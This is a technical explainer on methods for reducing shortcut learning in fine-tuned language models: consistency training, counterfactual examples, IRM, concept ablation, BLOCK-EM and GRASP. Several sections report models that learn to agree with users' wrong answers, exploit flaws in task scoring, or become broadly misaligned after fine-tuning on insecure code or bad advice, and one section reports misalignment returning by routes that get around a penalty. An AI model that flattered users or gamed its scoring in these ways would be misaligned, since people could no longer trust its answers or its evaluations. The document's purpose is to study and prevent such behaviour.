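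Adding the sentence to reviews without the correlation did no significant harm, so a developer working with a task mixture could describe a suspected shortcut without being certain it exists. But the wording can matter a lot. In a related experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a mathematics problem is always correct, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this, but "respond as if" was much less effective. Preliminary results from two other experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

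### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers across repeated attempts, differently worded prompts or other variations. It requires no description of the shortcut and usually no correct labels. Unstable answers are often wrong, but stable answers can be wrong too, because a model that follows a shortcut every time is already consistent.

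One method samples three answers to each prompt and trains the model on the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose 40% of a model's answers follow a shortcut. If those answers are always more probable than the others, the chance that the method selects one is $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. If they are always less probable, the chance is $0.4^3$, or 6%. Africa and Mani prove more generally that selection increases an unwanted behaviour when higher-scoring answers show more of it and reduces it when they show less.

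The paper tested seven consistency methods on models first fine-tuned to misbehave. Agreement with users' wrong answers fell in only 25% of 174 runs, which supports the paper's claim that consistency training can entrench bad behaviour. Exploitation of flaws in task scoring fell in 63% of runs, and broad misalignment after training on risky financial advice fell in 72%. In most cases, the score used for selection was only weakly related to misbehaviour, so selection can't explain most of these changes. Training on a single answer per prompt, without selection, often changed behaviour as much.

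On the ambiance reviews, reliance fell in 50% of 173 runs, which is what chance would give, so the results don't show that consistency training entrenches or removes this shortcut. A likely reason is that the model labelled reviews from the unused half of the filtered training set, where ambiance still went with high scores. The shortcut and the correct reading would then have led to similar answers, so agreement between answers couldn't favour one over the other.

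Two of the seven methods compare pairs of prompts with and without a misleading cue. One makes the model's internal activations similar for both prompts, and the share of answers that followed the ambiance pattern rose by 9.5 points on average. The other trains the model to give the same answer to both, and the share fell by 13.2 points. With 20 runs each, neither change was statistically significant. Across all their experiments, Africa and Mani report average MMLU scores of only 28% and 26% for these two methods, compared with about 52% for the others. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second method's apparent improvement could come partly from damage to the model.

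### Varied wording and counterfactual examples

Agreement across wordings can make a model less sensitive to templates, but neither this nor varied wording in the training data affects shortcuts based on topic. For shortcuts based on wording, Shaib and colleagues recommend more diverse syntax within each subject area. Their controlled training set had no such diversity, so it doesn't test this recommendation.

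The evidence suggests that how templates are assigned matters more than how many there are. When Wei and colleagues added templates to each FLAN dataset, performance on held-out tasks hardly changed, but each template still belonged to a particular dataset, and they didn't measure how much the model relied on wording. Gui and Ji's comparison of alphabetical and random letters is more informative because both versions hide the events, but only the random one keeps the letters from carrying other information. Lamb and colleagues trained with ten phrasings of each kind of focus instruction and found that new paraphrases worked about equally well. They didn't compare this with training on a single phrasing, so the variety may not be the cause.

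Murray and colleagues reduced the false denials learned from Tulu 3's data by adding questions with true premises, and so came closest to testing a remedy for a shortcut based on form. They kept the form and varied the answer, whereas diversifying syntax would vary the form instead. To test diversity alone, one could train two models on the same questions, worded to state each relation plainly. One model would see each relation in a fixed sentence pattern, and the other would see patterns assigned at random. If diversity works, the second model should lose much less accuracy when a question about one relation appears in a pattern from another.

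Adding true premises is one way to use counterfactual examples, which keep a cue but change the label, or change the cue and keep the label. These examples can work very well, as the rearranged sentence pairs did for BERT in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But a model may need far fewer examples to score well on the reversed test than to stop relying on the correlation.

In the earlier set of 1,000 reviews, the pizza rule is right 90% of the time and the praise rule 85%. Adding 60 reviews that go against the pizza correlation, half of them positive, lowers the pizza rule's accuracy to 84.9% (900 out of 1,060). The best prediction now follows praise whenever the cues conflict, and accuracy on the reversed test rises from 10% to 85%. Accuracy on aligned reviews is also 85%, so the gap between the two tests is zero. But for a review with praise, the best estimate of the probability of a positive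 label is still 97% with pizza and only 50% without it, so comparing probabilities can detect a reliance on pizza that comparing accuracies does not. Making pizza uninformative would take 800 added reviews that go against the correlation.

Rewriting each original review to have the opposite topic, and keeping both versions, would balance the data exactly. But if a language model does the rewriting, its style may distinguish the new reviews from the originals. Most of the new reviews would go against the old correlation, so the trained model could learn to associate pizza with its old label in ordinary reviews and with the opposite label in rewritten ones. Lamb and colleagues' sentiment data largely avoid this problem because a language model edited every review and the inserted word was chosen independently of the label. A language model could similarly rewrite every review to have a randomly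 chosen topic, and the reversed test could then use reviews that no model has edited.

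## Invariance penalties, concept ablation and gradient projection

Rewriting every example takes a lot of work and requires knowing which cue to change, so some methods leave the data alone and restrict what the model can learn from it. Invariance penalties use each example's source to discourage reliance on cues that predict the answer better in some sources than in others. Concept ablation hides a chosen concept from the model during training, which requires locating that concept first. Gradient projection blocks the strongest direction in the weight update, on the assumption that this direction carries the spurious factor.

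### Penalising cues that vary between sources

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of classifying photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one collection stand in green pastures, and 90% in another. The background then predicts "cow" more reliably in one collection than in the other, whereas a cow has the same shape in both. Developers usually shuffle the collections together, which destroys this evidence. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the collections separate and calls each one an environment.

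IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment at once. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Enforcing this constraint exactly would mean solving another optimisation problem for every environment at each step. In the practical version, IRMv1, $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$ is just a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1:

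$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

The penalty is zero in an environment if making all the predictions slightly stronger or weaker wouldn't reduce the loss there.

Suppose praise matches the sentiment of 75% of the reviews on each of two websites, and pizza matches it in 90% on the first and 80% on the second. (The percentages come from a two-feature example in Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*) Write the label and both cues as +1 or −1, and use half the squared error as the loss. The best prediction from praise alone is 0.5 times the cue on both websites. From pizza alone, it is 0.8 times the cue on the first and 0.6 on the second, so no single rule suits both:

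| Rule | Loss, both websites | Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ | Total for $\lambda = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 × pizza | 0.51 | 0.0098 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 × praise | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A model trained the ordinary way uses both cues but relies on pizza whenever they conflict. If the correlation reverses, so that pizza matches the sentiment in only 10% of reviews, this model is wrong 90% of the time. A model trained with IRM relies on praise and is still wrong only 25% of the time.

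### How the penalty can fail

IRMv1, the practical penalty, is weaker than the IRM constraint it replaces. Kamath and colleagues change the example so that praise matches the label in 90% of reviews in both environments, while pizza matches it in 80% in one and 75% in the other. Exact IRM still uses praise alone. But the scaling condition behind IRMv1 also allows a rule that uses both cues and has a lower training loss. This rule is overconfident when the cues agree and underconfident when they disagree. The two errors cancel in each environment, so scaling all the predictions together wouldn't lower the loss.

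When the pizza correlation reverses, the loss is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the rule that passes the weaker condition. All three rules choose between positive and negative based on praise, so they differ here only in confidence. Kamath and colleagues prove that the gap between exact IRM and the weaker version can persist even with infinitely many environments. They also find that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, because a cue that is stable in the population looks slightly unstable in any finite dataset.

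IRM's success also depends on the number of environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) separates features with a stable relation to the label from features whose relation changes. If the text is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than dimensions of changing features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on the changing features, and a rule that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the right predictor.

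Their result for nonlinear models is worse. They construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the correct predictor on the training data, yet has almost zero accuracy when the correlations reverse. A low penalty therefore can't show that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

### Results on three kinds of shortcut in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, from November 2026, tests IRMv1 on label-generated cues, confounding and selection. The two halves of each training set serve as the environments. The correlation differs in strength between them (70% and 90%, for example) and is reversed in the test set.

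The tasks were judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling romances from thrillers by their descriptions. A frozen DistilBERT turned each text into 768 numbers, and only a linear classifier on top of it learned anything. Ordinary training and IRM therefore had the same features and the same trainable weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on new data with the training correlations and then on the reversed test:

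| Mechanism | Task | Ordinary training | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-generated cue | Book reviews | 81.4 / 11.7 | 75.8 / 67.2 |
| | News | 81.0 / 41.7 | 76.9 / 79.8 |
| | Film genres | 81.2 / 14.7 | 79.0 / 72.8 |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 86.9 / 50.1 | 83.3 / 63.8 |
| | News | 86.2 / 24.4 | 74.5 / 69.9 |
| | Film genres | 74.0 / 62.2 | 71.8 / 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3 / 54.4 | 78.8 / 72.1 |
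| | News | 92.6 / 75.6 | 88.1 / 83.6 |
| | Film genres | 79.4 / 20.9 | 71.6 / 70.1 |

IRM scored 7 to 58 points higher than ordinary training on the reversed test in all nine cases, and 2 to 12 points lower on data with the training correlations. The difference between the two tests was 12 to 70 points after ordinary training and at most 20 after IRM. This smaller difference is much better evidence of reduced reliance on the shortcut than a higher score on a new dataset would be, but there is no control model to show how large the difference would be without a shortcut.

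The evidence is weakest for confounding. In an appendix that compares four values of $\lambda$ at four levels of label noise, ordinary training beat every version of IRM under confounding, on all three tasks and at every noise level. This is hard to reconcile with the main table or with the paper's statement that IRM consistently did better. The researchers also chose $\lambda = 100$ based on accuracy on reversed data, and a developer who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have such data.

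IRM needs the correlation to differ between the two environments, because its penalty can only detect relations that change between them. In the experiments, even a small difference helped, and larger differences generally helped more.

Two further experiments used more natural cues. In the first, the classifier read short biographies and had to decide which of two professions each person had. The person's gender was the usual one for the profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the test set reversed this correlation. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. It helped most when the professions were similar, probably because the rest of the text then made the answer less clear. For attorneys and paralegals, though, accuracy only rose from 8% to 47%, still below the 50% that always giving the same answer would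 achieve.

The second experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. After ordinary training, accuracy was 76% on reviews without an inserted name, 87% when the name fitted the sentiment and 57% when it was misleading. With the penalty set to $\lambda = 100$, these figures were 72%, 73% and 67%. Misleading names now lowered accuracy by only 5 points on average, but they lowered it by 15 points on negative reviews and raised it by 5 on positive ones, so the model was still using the names. A weaker penalty of $\lambda = 10$ kept accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training, but the model remained mostly as sensitive to the names.

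### Can the datasets in a mixture serve as environments?

Arjovsky and colleagues require the same pair of variables to be measured in every environment, under different conditions. IMDB and Yelp reviews meet this requirement if both use the answers "positive" and "negative". ANLI and RTE both test whether a premise entails a hypothesis, but ANLI has three possible answers and RTE has two. A developer would have to merge ANLI's "No" and "It's impossible to say", losing a distinction the model should learn. Sentiment and topic classification have no answers in common, so they share no relation that could be stable.

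The natural solution is to compute the penalty separately for each task, using only that task's datasets. This leaves few environments, at most two per task in Chen and colleagues' mixture and about five per cluster in FLAN. The features that vary between sources, such as topic and writing style, could easily have more dimensions than there are environments.

IRM can miss a spurious correlation when each dataset has its own template. It compares environments only where they share the same values of the representation, and if the model keeps the template in its representation, they share none. Suppose examples containing "pizza" are positive 90% of the time under one template and 80% of the time under the other. A single classifier can use the template to predict 90% in the first case and 80% in the second. These are the best predictions in both environments, so the constraint holds and the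 penalty is zero, even though the model relies on "pizza".

Sharing templates between datasets would stop the model from identifying the source by its template, but the content may still reveal it, as it does with film and restaurant reviews. The datasets also need similar proportions of each answer, or IRM would penalise reliance on even a valid cue such as praise.

The available data sources may not differ in how common a shortcut is. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* cites earlier work on entailment in which IRM helped little when the environments were the natural genres of MNLI. IRM did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. A developer who can construct such environments already knows the shortcut and could rebalance the data instead.

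The November study doesn't settle whether IRM would work in instruction tuning, because it used a separate linear classifier for each task, with a known cue and no instructions. Instruction tuning changes many more weights, so the model has more ways to satisfy the penalty on the training data while still using the shortcut.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It doesn't compare data sources but works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. If an unwanted concept corresponds to a direction $v$ of length 1, CAFT replaces each activation $h$ at the chosen layers with

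$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot v = 2$, so $h' = h - 2v = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. Because this component is removed during fine-tuning, the later layers can't learn to use the concept from that direction.

CAFT has two versions. One uses the principal components of the activations, which are their main directions of variation. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation using a few features that are easier to interpret. In both, a person has to decide which directions carry the unwanted concept.

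The best-known test uses Betley and colleagues' insecure code. Training on it makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions. According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 4.0% of a 32-billion-parameter model's coherent answers were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning. CAFT reduced this to 0.5% with principal components and 2.4% with a sparse autoencoder. The model also learned less of the task, writing vulnerable code in 84.8% of cases with principal components and 87.3% with the sparse autoencoder, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

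Some loss is likely whenever the removed concept overlaps with something the task needs. If the directions for food and sentiment have a cosine of 0.6, removing the food direction leaves the sentiment direction with 80% of its length. The choice of concept therefore matters, which *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tests with a related method in a clinical text model. Blocking features related to mortality during fine-tuning lowered the model's scores, while blocking the same number of features related to artifacts raised them, so the gain didn't come merely from having fewer features. But higher scores alone don't show how much the model had relied on the artifacts.

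### What happens when training continues

A model may find another way to represent the concept. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied this with a penalty instead of complete removal. They compared a normal Llama-3.1-8B with one that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice, and looked for features whose activity had changed. They kept 20 that passed a causal test, in which pushing the feature one way made the normal model misaligned and pushing it the other way made the misaligned model behave better.

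They then fine-tuned the normal model again, with a penalty that applied only when a feature's activity moved in the harmful direction from its original level, as measured in a frozen copy of the model. This reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. Penalising randomly chosen features did not have this effect, so the result depended on which features were penalised.

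The main experiments used a single pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the one with the penalty, so the model could get around the penalty without changes to the later layers. When they repeated the search, they found new features in the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower, so the original features had evidently covered only part of what the model could use.

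A broader restriction leaves the model fewer ways around it but can prevent useful learning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested a penalty on any difference between the new model's output probabilities and the original model's. The penalty prevented misalignment well, but models trained with it did poorly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. The best overall results came from mixing in ordinary instruction data selected for being much less probable under misaligned models than under an aligned one.

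### Removing a direction from the gradients

GRASP, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, needs no labelled concept. It restricts the changes to the weights and leaves the activations alone, so the model can go on using what it learned about the factor in pretraining. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small update $\Delta W$ for each of many weight matrices. The method has three stages:

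1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each matrix, compute the singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$. This splits the update into components, each of which reads from one input direction $v$ and writes to one output direction $u$. Keep $u$ and $v$ for the largest component and discard the rest of the update.
3. Fine-tune again from the original model, removing that component from every gradient $g$:

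$$g' = g - (u^\top g\, v)\,u v^\top.$$

Suppose the first fine-tuning and one later gradient are

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $\Delta W$ are 5 and 1, and the larger one has $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $u^\top g\,v = 2$, and

$$g' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} - 2\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

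The second row stays the same, so the model can still learn to read $v$ and write the result to the second output. Only the link from $v$ to $u$ is blocked. CAFT would have removed $v$ from the input to the whole matrix.

Choosing the largest component relies on the three assumptions behind Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' theory of fine-tuning: the spurious direction is consistent, the task is spread over $r$ directions, and the spurious part is much larger than the task part. A second theorem shows that, with a large dataset, the projection removes nearly all of the spurious part and at most about $1/\sqrt r$ of the task's average gradient, a limit of 25% for $r = 16$ and 10% for $r = 100$.

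Both theorems treat the spurious direction as fixed. They don't rule out a detour like the one in BLOCK-EM, so whether the factor returns is a question for experiments. On insecure code, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared GRASP with the same projection along a direction that they found from labelled answers:

| Training | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
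| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Misalignment came back in the second epoch with the labelled direction but was still absent after three epochs with GRASP, which kept 98% of the ordinary model's task score. The original model already wrote vulnerable code in 39.9% of cases. Counting only what fine-tuning had added, GRASP kept 97%. The test used 100 answers to each of eight questions, which is enough to show a large effect but covers few situations.

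The other two experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When it was trained on bad medical advice, 2.7% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, and GRASP reduced this to 0.5%. On medical questions, the model scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the intended style of subtly wrong advice, both with GRASP and with ordinary training. Removing the same direction from the activations during training left more misalignment (1.3%) but gave a higher style score (2.85), so neither method was better on both measures. Removing the direction only when the model answers left 0.3% misaligned, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 requests.

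The political experiment used Reddit posts about personal finance, most of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the measured probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%. With GRASP it rose to 39.7%, an increase of 6.1 points instead of 13.7.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report better financial advice with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 to 5, the content of the advice scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. By this measure, both methods made the model worse at its task, though the drop was about a quarter smaller with GRASP. The blocked direction may have encoded Reddit's casual style as well as the political slant.

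### When the task itself is the leading direction

GRASP removes the largest component whatever it contains. Suppose the two-answer sentiment task mainly needs one link, from praise to "positive", and that pizza provides a weaker link to another output direction that also favours "positive":

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; g' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

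The projection removes everything the model would have learned about praise and leaves the shortcut. This case violates the theorem's assumptions because the task has only one direction and is stronger than the spurious part. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues count it as an advantage that the theorem gives no guarantee here, but the algorithm has no step to detect the violation and stop.

They recommend inspecting the leading direction and checking for a gap between the largest singular value and the next. On average, the largest was 2.3 times the second in the medical experiments and 2.8 times in the political ones. But the example above has a ratio of 3, so a gap shows only that one direction dominates the update. They also argue that on insecure code the direction can't have carried the task, because the model still learned the task without it. But the model may have learned the task another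 way, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models did with misalignment.

A dominant direction also appears in ordinary instruction tuning. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) examines the LoRA updates from training Qwen3-8B on Alpaca. In the attention output projections, the leading output direction of the update was very similar across layers. This direction might encode the habit of answering instead of continuing the text, or a style that all of Alpaca's answers share. A developer would want to keep the habit but perhaps not the style, and the singular values don't distinguish them.

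Sun and Troitskii found classification shortcuts in the weakest components of the update, so searching the leading direction may miss them.

The results for CAFT, BLOCK-EM and GRASP come from models that each learned one narrow task. A mixture makes the task part more varied, which helps GRASP. But if only one of 50 equally weighted datasets links pizza to a positive label, that link's share of the average gradient falls to a fiftieth of what it was. The strongest direction is then more likely to be something that all the datasets share, such as giving a short answer from a list. Applying GRASP to the one dataset separately would restore the shortcut's share, but a single task with two answers may have so few directions of its own that the projection would damage it too.
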